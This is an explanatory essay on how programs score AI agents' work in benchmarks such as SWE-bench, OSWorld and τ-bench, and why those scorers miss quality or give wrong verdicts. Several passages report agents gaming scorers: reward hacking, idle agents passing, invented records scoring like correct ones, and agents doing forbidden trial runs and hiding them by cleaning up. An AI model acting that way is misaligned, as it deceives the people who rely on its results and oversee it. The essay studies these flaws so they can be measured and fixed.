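# What programmatic outcome scorers miss in the work of AI agents

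## How a program grades an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a text interface for running commands), a file editor or a booking system. Agents fix software, process refunds and fill in forms. Researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring each attempt. On most agent benchmarks, a program scores the attempts.

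An agent's workspace is the files, databases and services it can change during a task. The final state is the workspace when the agent stops. The execution trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and the replies it received. A programmatic scorer is a program that scores the final state, and sometimes part of the trace, by fixed rules, with no human or model judgement.

An agent's final message to the user is a poor guide to what it did. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, so a programmatic scorer checks the database.

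### One task from start to finish

Take an invented case. A small program keeps a person's documents, which are plain-text and Markdown files (Markdown is text with simple formatting marks), in a folder called the library. The program already has a command, `export archive`, that packs the library into a ZIP file. An agent gets access to the program's code, the owner's library and a sample library for trying things out, together with this instruction:

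> Add a command, `import archive`, that takes a ZIP file and copies the documents in it into the library, keeping their subfolders. If the library already has a document at the same path, leave it alone and skip the new one. At the end, print the counts in the form "Imported 3, skipped 1". If the file is not a ZIP archive, print "Not a valid archive" and change nothing. Do trial runs on the sample library only, never on the owner's.

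The task's author has also written a reference solution, which is a known good answer, and six functional tests, which check that the software gives the required output for a given input. The agent cannot see these hidden tests while it works. Each test starts from a fresh temporary library, and every document in the test archives is a plain-text file.

1. Import three documents into an empty library. All three arrive with their text unchanged.
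2. Import a document that sits in a subfolder named `letters`. It arrives in `letters`.
3. Import one document that the library already has and one that it lacks. The old document keeps its text, and the new one arrives.
4. Import three new documents and one existing one. The command prints "Imported 3, skipped 1".
5. Import a text file renamed to look like a ZIP file. The command prints "Not a valid archive", and the library stays as it was.
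6. Run the old `export archive` command on a library of two documents. The ZIP file contains both.

On the untouched code the first five tests fail, because the command does not exist yet, and the sixth passes.

A control program, the harness, now starts a container (a sealed-off, disposable computing environment), copies in the code and the libraries, and gives the agent the instruction. The agent reads the code, edits some files, tries its new command a few times and stops, either because it declares the work finished or because it has reached its step limit. The harness then copies in the six tests and runs them. It counts the task as solved if all six pass and as failed otherwise. Nothing else affects the result, including how readable the new code is and what the agent wrote in its closing message.

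*Veritas* (2026), a system that generates scorers automatically, uses a short contract to set out much the same arrangement for terminal tasks. The scorer runs after the agent has finished, can access only what the agent left behind, and reports a pass by exiting with code 0, which programs use to signal success.

### What the checks read

The archive case is modeled on the grader in *SWE-bench*, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can accept or decline. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported problem and also changed the project's tests. They then split each pull request in two, using the changes to the tests as the hidden tests and the remaining changes as the reference solution.

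Jimenez and colleagues sorted the tests by running them before and after applying the reference solution. Tests that failed before and passed after are called fail-to-pass, and they show whether the agent fixed the problem. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both times, show whether it broke anything that used to work. The researchers dropped tasks with no fail-to-pass test. They also dropped tasks whose tests call a function that the reference solution introduced, since an agent couldn't guess the function's name from the problem report. That left 2,294 tasks.

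The model under test submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. Grading then goes like this:

1. Restore the code to its state just before the human change, and install it.
2. Apply the hidden tests.
3. Apply the model's patch. If it does not fit, try to repair its formatting and apply it again.
4. Run the tests and save the log.
5. Read each test's result from the log and compare the results with the two lists.

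The task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes. A test missing from the log counts as a failure, and a patch that does not apply scores zero. In the median task, the fail-to-pass list has one test and the pass-to-pass list has 51, so the tests usually check old behaviour much more broadly than new behaviour.

Much office work has no existing test suite. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard, each with its own check. The harness restores a virtual machine from a snapshot, opens the files and applications the task needs, and lets the agent work. Afterwards it may save files or reopen applications, because work that exists only on the screen is hard to inspect. A "getter" function then fetches the relevant part of the final state, and an evaluator function decides whether it is correct.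 If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser, the getter fetches the browser's cookie data and the evaluator looks for Amazon's. If the task was to produce a table, the getter fetches the spreadsheet file.

This takes a lot of custom work. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluation functions, and for the mail program Thunderbird they needed reverse-engineering tools to decrypt the account information. They also included 30 impossible tasks, where the agent gets credit for declaring failure, so the scorer relies on the agent's report for those tasks. Agents have since improved at these short tasks, and by June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a revised version of the benchmark. The successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has longer tasks and checks the final state at about 27 points per task on average.

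In business software, a scorer can inspect the records an agent leaves behind. *WorkArena* (2024) tests agents in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests. For tasks that create records, its scorer queries the database for the agent's entries and compares their values with the expected ones. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) also checks results on the live platforms it uses, which are ServiceNow, the code-hosting service GitLab and the business-management system ERPNext. The tasks in *LegacyWorld* (2026) include adding a patient in a dental practice's software. Its scorer compares the state before and after the run, and passes the agent only if the intended change was made and nothing else it monitors changed. It ignores the agent's own report of success.

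A record check can allow the agent to solve a task in different ways. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) generated 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in the business system Odoo. In one example, two customers each order ten units of a product, the warehouse holds five, and two suppliers offer the rest at the same price and delivery time. The agent may pick either supplier and give the five units in stock to either customer. The scorer accepts any final set of records that meets the constraints at the lowest possible cost. It verifies this with about 56 checks on an easy task and 123 on a hard one.

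The strictest variant compares the whole final database with the one that ought to result. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, put agents in the role of a customer-service worker, with a second language model playing the customer. In one task the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two pieces of furniture for cheaper versions. If only one of the two is possible she prefers whichever saves more, and she wants to know both amounts. Under the shop's rules a single outcome is correct: the agent returns the bottle, refunds it to a particular card and changes nothing else. The score is a product,

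r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required strings, here "54.04" and "41.64". Otherwise each is 0, so one miss is enough to fail the task.

Exact comparison works only if a task has exactly one correct end state. Yao and colleagues had to rewrite the customer's instructions until no ambiguity remained, and they ran each shop task more than 40 times to find remaining ambiguities. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) relaxes this requirement. Its scorer compares snapshots of the database from before and after the run and lists every row that the agent added, deleted or modified. The task's author writes conditions that the list must meet, such as one new calendar event with a certain title, and names fields to ignore, such as timestamps. The agent fails the task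 if it makes any change that the conditions and ignored fields don't cover. Pysklo and colleagues criticize τ-bench for not checking whether the agent altered unrelated data, but this seems inconsistent with Yao and colleagues' description, since a database with a stray change would not match the expected one. The real advantage of *Agent-Diff* is that the task's author can leave some details of a correct answer open.

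### What a record of actions adds

An agent can act very differently in two runs and still produce the same final state. Yao and colleagues note that, under their own scorer, an agent might issue a return without asking the customer to confirm, which violates the shop's policy, and the final database would still be correct. They therefore describe a full score as necessary for success but possibly not sufficient.

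Some scorers also apply fixed rules to a limited part of the trace, typically the list of tool calls with their inputs and the system's replies. Anthropic's example for a refund task checks that the agent called the identity-verification tool, that the refund was at most $100 and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which covers customer-management software, requires some calls in a set order, such as validating a transfer before executing it, and forbids unauthorised tool attempts. If the system refuses such an attempt, the database doesn't change, so the attempt appears only in the log.

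The scorer in *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate kinds of evidence, the final state and an event log. It shows whether the agent reached the goal, whether it kept to the process constraints (rules about how the task may be done) and whether evidence supports the agent's report, and it also gives a combined result. The separate results distinguish a correct result achieved through a forbidden operation from one accompanied by an unfounded claim.

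In the archive case, a log of shell commands could show that the agent did its trial runs on the owner's library. The six tests cannot detect this, and inspecting the library might not reveal it either if the agent cleaned up afterwards.

A scorer that checks an agent's trace for one particular sequence of calls will reject an agent that found another good route, which is why Pysklo and colleagues prefer to grade the change in the data. Most tasks in τ-bench also leave checks on actions out of the main score, although the benchmark supports them, according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a study of how to improve agent benchmarks.

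### False passes and false failures

A scorer can err by accepting a run whose work does not meet the task's requirements (a false pass) or by rejecting one whose work does (a false failure).

Suppose the agent's `import archive` command handles plain-text files but silently drops Markdown ones. The command is defective because the library holds both kinds, but it passes all six tests because the test archives contain only plain text. Now suppose a different agent writes a command that works correctly and prints "Not a valid archive" on the error channel, where command-line programs usually send such messages. If test 5 reads only the normal output channel, the command fails it. This is a false failure because the instruction did not mention channels.

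Real benchmarks have the same problem. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a scorer that checked only the points along the way would also accept a driving route. Scorers can also reject correct work. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found a task that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place. Anthropic also reports that the scorer on a successor to τ-bench recorded a failure when its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's author had foreseen.

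Benchmark developers commonly run two controls. They apply the reference solution, which must pass, and run an agent that does nothing, which must fail. *TerminalWorld* (2026) put its 1,530 command-line tasks through both, and Rana and Ivanov report the right result on all 300 of their tasks. These controls catch a scorer that rejects the reference solution or accepts an untouched workspace. They are much weaker evidence about the cases in between, which include the Markdown bug, the error-channel message and nearly all real submissions. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures and judged 10.7% of them to be successes.

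### Why developers grade this way

Once a scorer exists, using it again takes almost no effort. METR's *Research Update*, from an organisation that measures what AI models can do, notes that the tests are reusable, run quickly and don't require anyone to review the work by hand. Most of the effort goes into building the scorer. Xie and colleagues spent about two hours writing and examining the check for each task, and about 1,800 hours on the benchmark as a whole. The same checks can then grade any number of models. Rana and Ivanov ran 16,159 trials, far more than a panel of accountants could have read.

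A fixed rule also gives the same result for the same final state every time, provided that the scorer doesn't depend on anything that changes, such as a live website. Agents are less consistent, and the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Because grading is cheap, it is practical to run each task many times and measure this variation. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, which is the chance that k separate attempts at a task all succeed. An agent that succeeds three times in four has a pass^3 of 0.75³, or about 42%. This reliability matters a great deal to a company that wants its customers to use the agent.

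Final-state scoring also helps in comparing models. Pysklo and colleagues start every run of a task from an identical database, so the starting conditions cannot explain a difference in scores. Because a final-state scorer does not check how an agent did the task, it can grade very different kinds of agent by the same standard. Rana and Ivanov used the same checks for agents that write code, agents that work through a browser and agents that click on a picture of the screen.

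The last attraction of programmatic scorers is their use in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires an enormous number of rewards, which a programmatic scorer can supply without a person grading each attempt. Training with rewards from such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Some systems combine these checks with other judgement. In *Agent World Model* (2026), code inspects the database before and after each attempt, and a language model uses the result and the trace to determine the reward.

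In this way, a scorer built to measure a model can end up helping to shape it. Partly for this reason, METR expects AI systems to do better on tasks that a program can grade than on other tasks.

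## Why these scorers favour outcomes that are easy to verify

A programmatic scorer works in two stages. It runs its checks on the final workspace, and then it combines the results into a score. Write w for the workspace, φ(w) for what the checks read from it, and f for the rule that combines the results. The score is then

f(φ(w)).

In the archive-import case, φ(w) is a list of six test results, and f returns 1 if all six are passes and 0 otherwise.

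Suppose two agents leave different workspaces, w₁ and w₂, but every check gives the same result on both. Then φ(w₁) = φ(w₂), so the scores are equal whatever f is. Even if one workspace holds far better work, no change to the weights, the pass mark or the rules for partial credit can make the scores differ, because f receives only the check results.

Only a change to φ can help, and in practice that means adding checks. Each new check may separate workspaces that got the same results on the old checks. Six pass-or-fail tests can sort workspaces into at most 2⁶ = 64 groups, and ten tests into at most 1,024. An agent could write a practically unlimited number of programs, so most groups stay large, and they still contain both good and bad work unless the checks happen to capture everything that matters. The checks can also cover a log of the agent's actions, but the same argument then applies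 to the workspace and the log together.

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in their own benchmark. Agents had to fetch trade records page by page from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and subtotals, and submit a clean set. The original scorer checked the submission's format, the agent's description of it and the agent's log, but never compared the records with the true ones. The correct records scored 0.987, and so did an invented set with a consistent description and log. An empty file with a tidy description and log still scored 0.648. Attaching a contradictory description to the correct records lowered their score by 0.398.

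The repair changed φ to compare the submitted records with the true ones. Every model still tied, because the harness was making all the difficult decisions. Once the models had to make those decisions too, eight that had previously tied scored between 0 and 0.974.

This argument applies only to pairs of workspaces that get the same result on every check, so the score may still be informative on average. For example, if agents that pass more tests also tend to write tidier code, the score predicts tidiness even though no check measures it. Whether agents show this tendency is an empirical question.

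### Five blind spots

A typical set of functional tests checks only some parts of the workspace, on some inputs, at one moment, and the scorer reports only a pass or a fail. Each of these limits leaves out information about the agent's work.

Perhaps nobody will read the code or its documentation. In the archive case, an agent could write the import command as a single 400-line function with meaningless variable names, leave it out of the help page, and still pass all six tests. Working programs often differ in this way. *PreMaQ* (2026), a paper on predicting code quality before a model writes the code, compared correct solutions to the same tasks from different models. The best and worst differed substantially in maintainability, which is how easily other people or agents can understand, correct and extend the work later.

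Some requirements apply to every possible input. Tests try only a few inputs, so they can expose a violation but cannot show that none exists. Security is especially hard to test because attackers look for inputs that the author did not consider. For example, a ZIP archive can contain a file whose name starts with `../`, which can make a careless import command write outside the library, and none of the six tests includes such a file. Models do make this mistake. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, ran 32 models on 119 short programming tasks, each with functional tests and a simulated attack. On archive extraction, the C and C++ programs reproduced an example from the prompt that lacked a path check, and the Python programs called a library function without its filter. Most of the Go programs, which had neither an example nor a library function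 to rely on, included their own check.

Events during the run may leave no trace in the final state. For example, an agent might do forbidden trial runs on the owner's library and then clean up after them.

The final state also does not show how hard the next change will be. If the agent copies the ZIP-handling code from `export archive` instead of reusing it, both commands work today, but whoever adds support for encrypted archives will have to do it twice. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark built around successive changes to the same code, argues that tests on a single snapshot miss this because the consequences of design decisions build up only as the code evolves. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) at Tessl, a vendor of tools for coding agents, argue that hidden tests grade only local behaviour, so an agent can pass them all while degrading the codebase in ways a reviewer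 would immediately reject.

Finally, failed runs differ in how close they came to success. An agent might write a complete and correct import command but forget the one line that registers it with the program. The first five tests then fail, as they do on the untouched code, so even a scorer that gave partial credit could not distinguish this run from one in which the agent did nothing. If the agent only gets the wording of the summary line wrong, the test results do differ from those of an idle agent, but the all-or-nothing rule f discards the difference.

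These gaps are systematic because some outcomes are easier to check than others. A line or two of code can check that a file exists or that a string matches, and it gives the same answer every time, whereas checking that a help page is clear takes a reader. An author with limited time will write the quick, stable checks, so φ comes to consist mostly of them.

### Which tasks get into a benchmark

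Verifiability also affects the choice of tasks. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) gives rules for task authors, based on experience with Terminal-Bench. A program must be able to check the task, be nearly certain to catch errors and accept correct solutions, and should produce no spurious failures over hundreds of runs. Bercovich says authors should reject any task with subjective grading, such as a request to make a game more fun. They should also grade the outcome rather than the process, except where a process constraint prevents cheating.

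Bercovich recommends short instructions too, partly because the tests might miss any added detail. This is good advice for anyone who wants a trustworthy score, but it also means that task writers tend to drop requirements that have no check, and that the score, by design, doesn't reflect how the agent behaved while doing the task.

Other benchmarks apply the same filter. *A Matter of TASTE* counts a task as valid only if it can be checked automatically. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses 99 tasks to test agents that create and reuse their own tools, but its strict analysis counts only the tasks with a deterministic verifier and reports the others separately. SWE-bench kept only pull requests that came with tests. Gorinova and colleagues point out that this leaves tasks with a clearly described problem and a cleanly merged solution, whereas developers also ask agents to design interfaces,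 upgrade dependencies and choose between architectures.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two conditions for a benchmark. An agent must succeed at the task if and only if it has the capability the benchmark is meant to measure, and the scorer must return a positive result if and only if the agent has succeeded. Dropping tasks that are hard to check helps to meet the second condition, but it can undermine the first, because a set of easily checked coding tasks is a poor sample of software engineering.

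*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) presents tasks in spatial biology, the study of where in a tissue particular cells and genes are active. In each task, an agent starts from raw measurements and must reach a scientific conclusion. Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues took candidate conclusions from published studies, tried to reproduce them, and had other scientists attempt the tasks. They kept a task only if its conclusion could be reproduced from the data, fitted a constrained answer format and allowed deterministic grading. When they could not build a verifiable grader, it was usually because the claim did not reproduce, the agent had been given the wrong amount of context, or the range of possible answers was still too open.

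In the first two situations, the lack of a grader was a useful sign of a problem with the task. A benchmark is better off without a published claim that its own data do not support. The third situation is different, because an open range of answers is normal in research. Diks and colleagues dealt with it by narrowing the task. In one evaluation, the agent has to find what distinguishes the lung tumour regions most closely related to distant metastases. It picks from a fixed list of biological programs and marks each choice as enriched or depleted, whereas a scientist would formulate the answer.

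The narrower format makes exact grading possible, but Diks and colleagues acknowledge that it marks some valid conclusions wrong because nobody anticipated them. The tasks are also still very hard to do, even though they are easy to verify. The best systems passed 8 of 72 attempts.

METR raises the same concern about its own comparison of test results with manual review. It selected 18 software issues for which the original developer had written tests, so its sample had many good tests, while much real code has few explicit ones. METR suggests that its issues may therefore be more clearly scoped than typical ones, so an agent's pass rate on them may not carry over to vaguer requests.

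### When the lower-scoring agent is the better choice

Even on a well-chosen set of tasks, accounting for quality that the scorer doesn't measure can reverse a ranking of agents. In an invented example, two agents attempt the same 100 tasks, and a solution counts as usable if its owner can adopt it without further work.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 80 | 70 |
| Share of passes that are usable | 40% | 60% |
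| Usable solutions | 32 | 42 |
| Passes that need more work | 48 | 28 |

B delivers ten more usable solutions than A and leaves its owner fewer defective passes to find, even though A leads the leaderboard by ten points. If no failed run is usable, the number of usable solutions is the number of passes times the share of passes that are usable. B therefore delivers more usable solutions whenever the ratio of its usable share to A's is larger than the ratio of A's passes to B's. Here A passes 80/70, or about 1.14, times as many tasks as B, and B's usable share is 1.5 times A's. Any usable share above 46% would be enough for B to deliver more usable solutions.

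The share of passing code that is usable matters more as pass rates rise. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review and re-test of methods for improving generated code, reports that the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks, by September 2026. When systems pass nearly every test, almost all the remaining difference in their usefulness comes from qualities the tests don't measure.

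Real models show mismatches between test results and quality. *APEX-SWE* (2026) grades software work with both tests and a rubric (a written list of quality criteria). On tasks that involve connecting systems, Kimi K2 Instruct passed 18.3% but scored 75.0% on the rubric. Grok 4 passed 36.3% but scored only 46.4% for robustness, the lowest among models with similar pass rates. In *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), a comparison of open code models, the model with the best structural quality did worst on functional tests.

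These results show that a pass rate is a poor guide to the quality of a particular model's code. None of them is quite the reversal in the table, because well-structured code that does not work is not usable either. Pass rate and code quality do agree at the top of *APEX-SWE*, where Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did well on both.

### Selecting and training by the score

Scores also influence what developers build. A company adopts the model at the top of the leaderboard, an engineer keeps whichever version of an agent scores best, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a reward for passing all the tests as a standard recipe for training software agents.

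Under such a reward, a tidy solution and a messy one get the same score if both pass. Training will tend to remove tidiness if tidying up uses steps that could have gone into passing another test, but will improve it as a by-product if tidy code comes from the same understanding that makes code work. An agent may also learn to raise its score by exploiting the checks, which is known as reward hacking. METR warns that optimising for algorithmic scores could increase reward hacking without making agents correspondingly more productive.

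*HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) isolates part of this pressure. It gave 18 models the functional requirements for hardware designs and low-level device code, without mentioning security. A second model then reported only functional problems, through up to five rounds of revision. By the end, the models met between 93% and 98% of the functional requirements but only 37% to 46% of the security requirements.

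Fixing the faults that the functional tests detected also improved security a little, but nowhere near enough. Claude 4.5 Opus went from 37% on a single attempt to 43%, and Qwen3-Coder-30B, which started with many more functional faults, went from 28% to 40%. The models were revising their work within a task, not being trained, but the feedback left out security just as a reward based on functional tests would.

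Other scorers can have the same problem as functional tests. Kadam studied a ranker that chose among several solutions to each problem, based partly on a static analyser, a program that flags likely faults without running the code. When the ranker had more solutions to choose from, the code it chose had fewer maintainability warnings, but for both Gemma models in the study, that code passed fewer hidden tests on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems.

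Kadam also tried sending the analyser's warnings back to the model for correction. This removed more than 60% of the maintainability warnings found in single attempts, but for all four models, a model judge rated the corrected code lower than code from simple selection. The losses in correctness may be partly specific to HumanEval+, which is probably in the models' training data. On problems from programming contests held after that data was collected, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error.

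There is also good evidence that these qualities improve together. Kadam compared thirteen models current in October 2026. Those that solved more of the recent contest problems had fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines (correlation −0.96) and fewer security warnings (−0.97), and a model judge rated their code higher (0.90). Solving more problems correlated only weakly with speed (0.22 and 0.15 on two measures of efficiency).

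Santos de Moura and colleagues followed seven families of models through three releases each. In every family, the newest flagship wrote more working, secure code than the first. In the least encouraging case, from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, while the share that worked but were insecure barely changed, ending at 28%. Insecure programs therefore fell from roughly 45% to 30% of working programs. In the terms of the table above, both the pass rate and the usable share rose.

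Passing tests and meeting softer goals, such as security and documentation, don't seem to be in basic conflict. *SecureVibe* (2026) trained models to write secure code, and the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified also rose. METR saw agents make decent but incomplete progress on goals such as documentation, and thinks performance on these may be improving at a similar pace to performance on tests, but from a lower level.

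Comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of training on test results, because newer models also differ in size, data and training methods. Two scores can also be highly correlated and still far apart. On SusVibes, a set of tasks in real code repositories with separate functional and security tests, Kadam found that every frontier model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests.

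A result from Chen and colleagues may explain how both can be true. When their prompts did not mention security, they found no significant correlation between a model's general coding ability and the security of its code. When they added a general security reminder or named the kinds of vulnerability to avoid, the better coders wrote more secure code. The stronger models apparently had the knowledge but often did not apply it unless the prompt mentioned security, and a reward that depends only on functional tests does not encourage them to.

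## Wrong verdicts on the outcome itself

Functional tests are designed to measure whether the agent did the task, and sometimes they get that wrong. This is a different problem from missing poor tidiness or documentation, which they are not designed to measure, and it needs a different fix. A maintainability check can flag a working program that is unreadable, but keeping the tests from rejecting a correct program requires improving the tests themselves.

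### Good work that scorers reject

In July 2026 Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 recorded runs that the scorers of five computer-use benchmarks had marked as failures. Besides OSWorld and WorkArena, the benchmarks were WebArena (tasks on self-hosted websites), VisualWebArena (tasks that also involve images) and AssistantBench (questions that agents must answer from the open web).

The researchers drew existing runs at random from public collections. They set a quota for each benchmark and spread the sample across different agents and, for OSWorld, different applications. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently read every run, including its screenshots, and labelled whether the agent, the scorer or the task was at fault. If it was the agent, they also labelled the type of mistake. Their labels differed on 74 runs, mostly over the type of mistake. Two groups of people then labelled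 those 74 runs and 30 others, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. The researchers used the groups' label when they agreed and a majority vote when they didn't. The remaining 46 runs kept the label that the two models shared.

By this count, 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the scorer rejected its work. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken, so no agent could have passed.

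| Benchmark | Failures examined | Valid work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 (14.0%) | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 (13.0%) | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 (21.7%) | 2 |

One WebArena agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the scorer failed it. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another. An OSWorld task about the battery percentage was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery.

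WorkArena's scorer compares fields in database records, where correct answers rarely vary. WebArena's scorer partly matches text, and a correct answer can have many wordings. This probably explains why WebArena's scorer made more errors, but the samples are small. Finding no errors in 24 WorkArena runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, and finding five in 23 WebArena runs is compatible with a rate of about 10% to 42%.

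The overall figure also depends on who does the judging and what evidence they see. On the 104 runs that all four judges labelled, Claude Sonnet called 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and one of the human groups called 20.2% wrong. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

Suppose an agent passes 60 out of 100 tasks. If 10.7% of its 40 failures were really successes, its corrected score would be about 64. This correction can only raise the score, because Dong and colleagues sampled only failures and so could not estimate how many recorded passes were wrong.

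False failures can also accumulate after a benchmark's release. In 2025, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reported that 13 of OSWorld's 46 tasks in the Chrome browser no longer worked because the websites they relied on had changed. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

### Wrong work that gets through

False passes in code often come from thin test coverage. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured this on SWE-bench, using patches from the agents of the time. One example concerns PolyFit, a function in a charting library that fits a curve through points. The task was to make it handle missing values in the x and y columns. The benchmark's test blanked the same rows in both columns and checked that the curve matched the one fitted without those rows.

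The reference solution drops any row that lacks an x or y value. One agent's patch removed the blanks from each column separately. On the test's data, both columns lost the same number of values, so the patch passed. Yu and colleagues added a test with seven points, one of which lacked only its x value. This left the patch with six x values and seven y values, and it stopped with an error. The same code has a worse fault that neither test would catch. If one row lacks x and a different row lacks y, the columns have equal lengths, and the patch fits a curve through wrongly paired points without any warning.

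Yu and colleagues looked for tasks with weak tests by having GPT-4o write additional tests based on each problem report, the code and the existing tests. They ran the new tests on the reference solution and on the patches that had passed the original tests. When a patch behaved differently from the reference solution, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests had been too weak. The team found 36 under-tested tasks in two selections from SWE-bench, including 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

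Yu and colleagues also found faults in the program that reads test results from the log. It sometimes mistook part of a two-line entry for a test's name and so missed the real test. Repairing it exposed 79 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified that had counted as passes. In all, they identified 345 such patches across the two selections. Only about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had insufficient tests, but the corrections changed the rank of 11 leaderboard entries, about a quarter of the total. The number of false passes may be higher, since this method finds only faults that GPT-4o's tests trigger.

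A scorer's tests can also cover too few kinds of input. KernelBench, which grades code for graphics processors, ran each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the arrays that held them. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

An agent can pass by doing nothing. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The database should then stay unchanged, so an agent that returns empty replies passes all of these tasks. It scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. A good agent would look up the booking, apply the rule and explain the refusal, but comparing databases cannot distinguish this from doing nothing. The problem is much smaller in the retail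 tasks, where Zhang and colleagues found that an idle agent passed 5 of 115.

All these scorers compare the agent's work with a right answer. Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, ComtradeBench, originally did not, and they surveyed nine agent benchmarks to see how common that defect is. They classed six as checking outcomes: τ-bench, SWE-bench, OSWorld, WebArena, AgentBench and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard checks whether a tool call meets a written specification, but not whether the call achieves anything. ToolBench relies on a model judge and has no right answers to compare with. ComtradeBench was the only one that graded only the form of the submission and the agent's account of it.

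Zhang and colleagues ran the scorer on prepared answers for four of the nine benchmarks. GAIA's scorer accepted five correct answers and five harmless reformattings of them, and rejected five invented answers. For the other five benchmarks, they only read the scorer's code. Nine well-known benchmarks are not a representative sample, and the census records whether a scorer checks the outcome, not how thoroughly. SWE-bench is in the outcome group even though the faulty PolyFit patch passed its tests.

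### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench's tests also reject correct work. OpenAI tried to fix this in 2024 by having 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks. According to *Veritas*, they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed the review.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many of the benchmark's tasks were still flawed. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The reviewers found serious problems in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the task did not specify. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the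 task did not mention.

One task asks for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to take account of type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds). The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the human developers happened to create for their fix, so a solution without a function of that name fails before the tests examine any diagrams. Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out such tasks when they built SWE-bench, but they missed this one. In another task, the human change fixed three problems and the tests check all three, but the instruction describes only one.

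The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, where faulty tests are most common. As agents improve, they solve more of the sound tasks, so flawed tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures. The 82 flawed tasks were 16% of the benchmark, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may not have been real.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. The tasks come from public repositories, which model developers also use as training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

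The two faults make each other worse, because an agent that remembers the original fix can pass an unfair test that an equally skilled agent without that memory would fail. In one task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instruction does not specify. While working on that task, GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's later history that the parameter existed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

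Later scores are further evidence of this. Kadam gives a score of 97% for September 2026. A system with that score fails only about 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI called flawed. Either the reviewers judged many of those tasks too harshly, or the system knew or guessed details that the instructions leave out.

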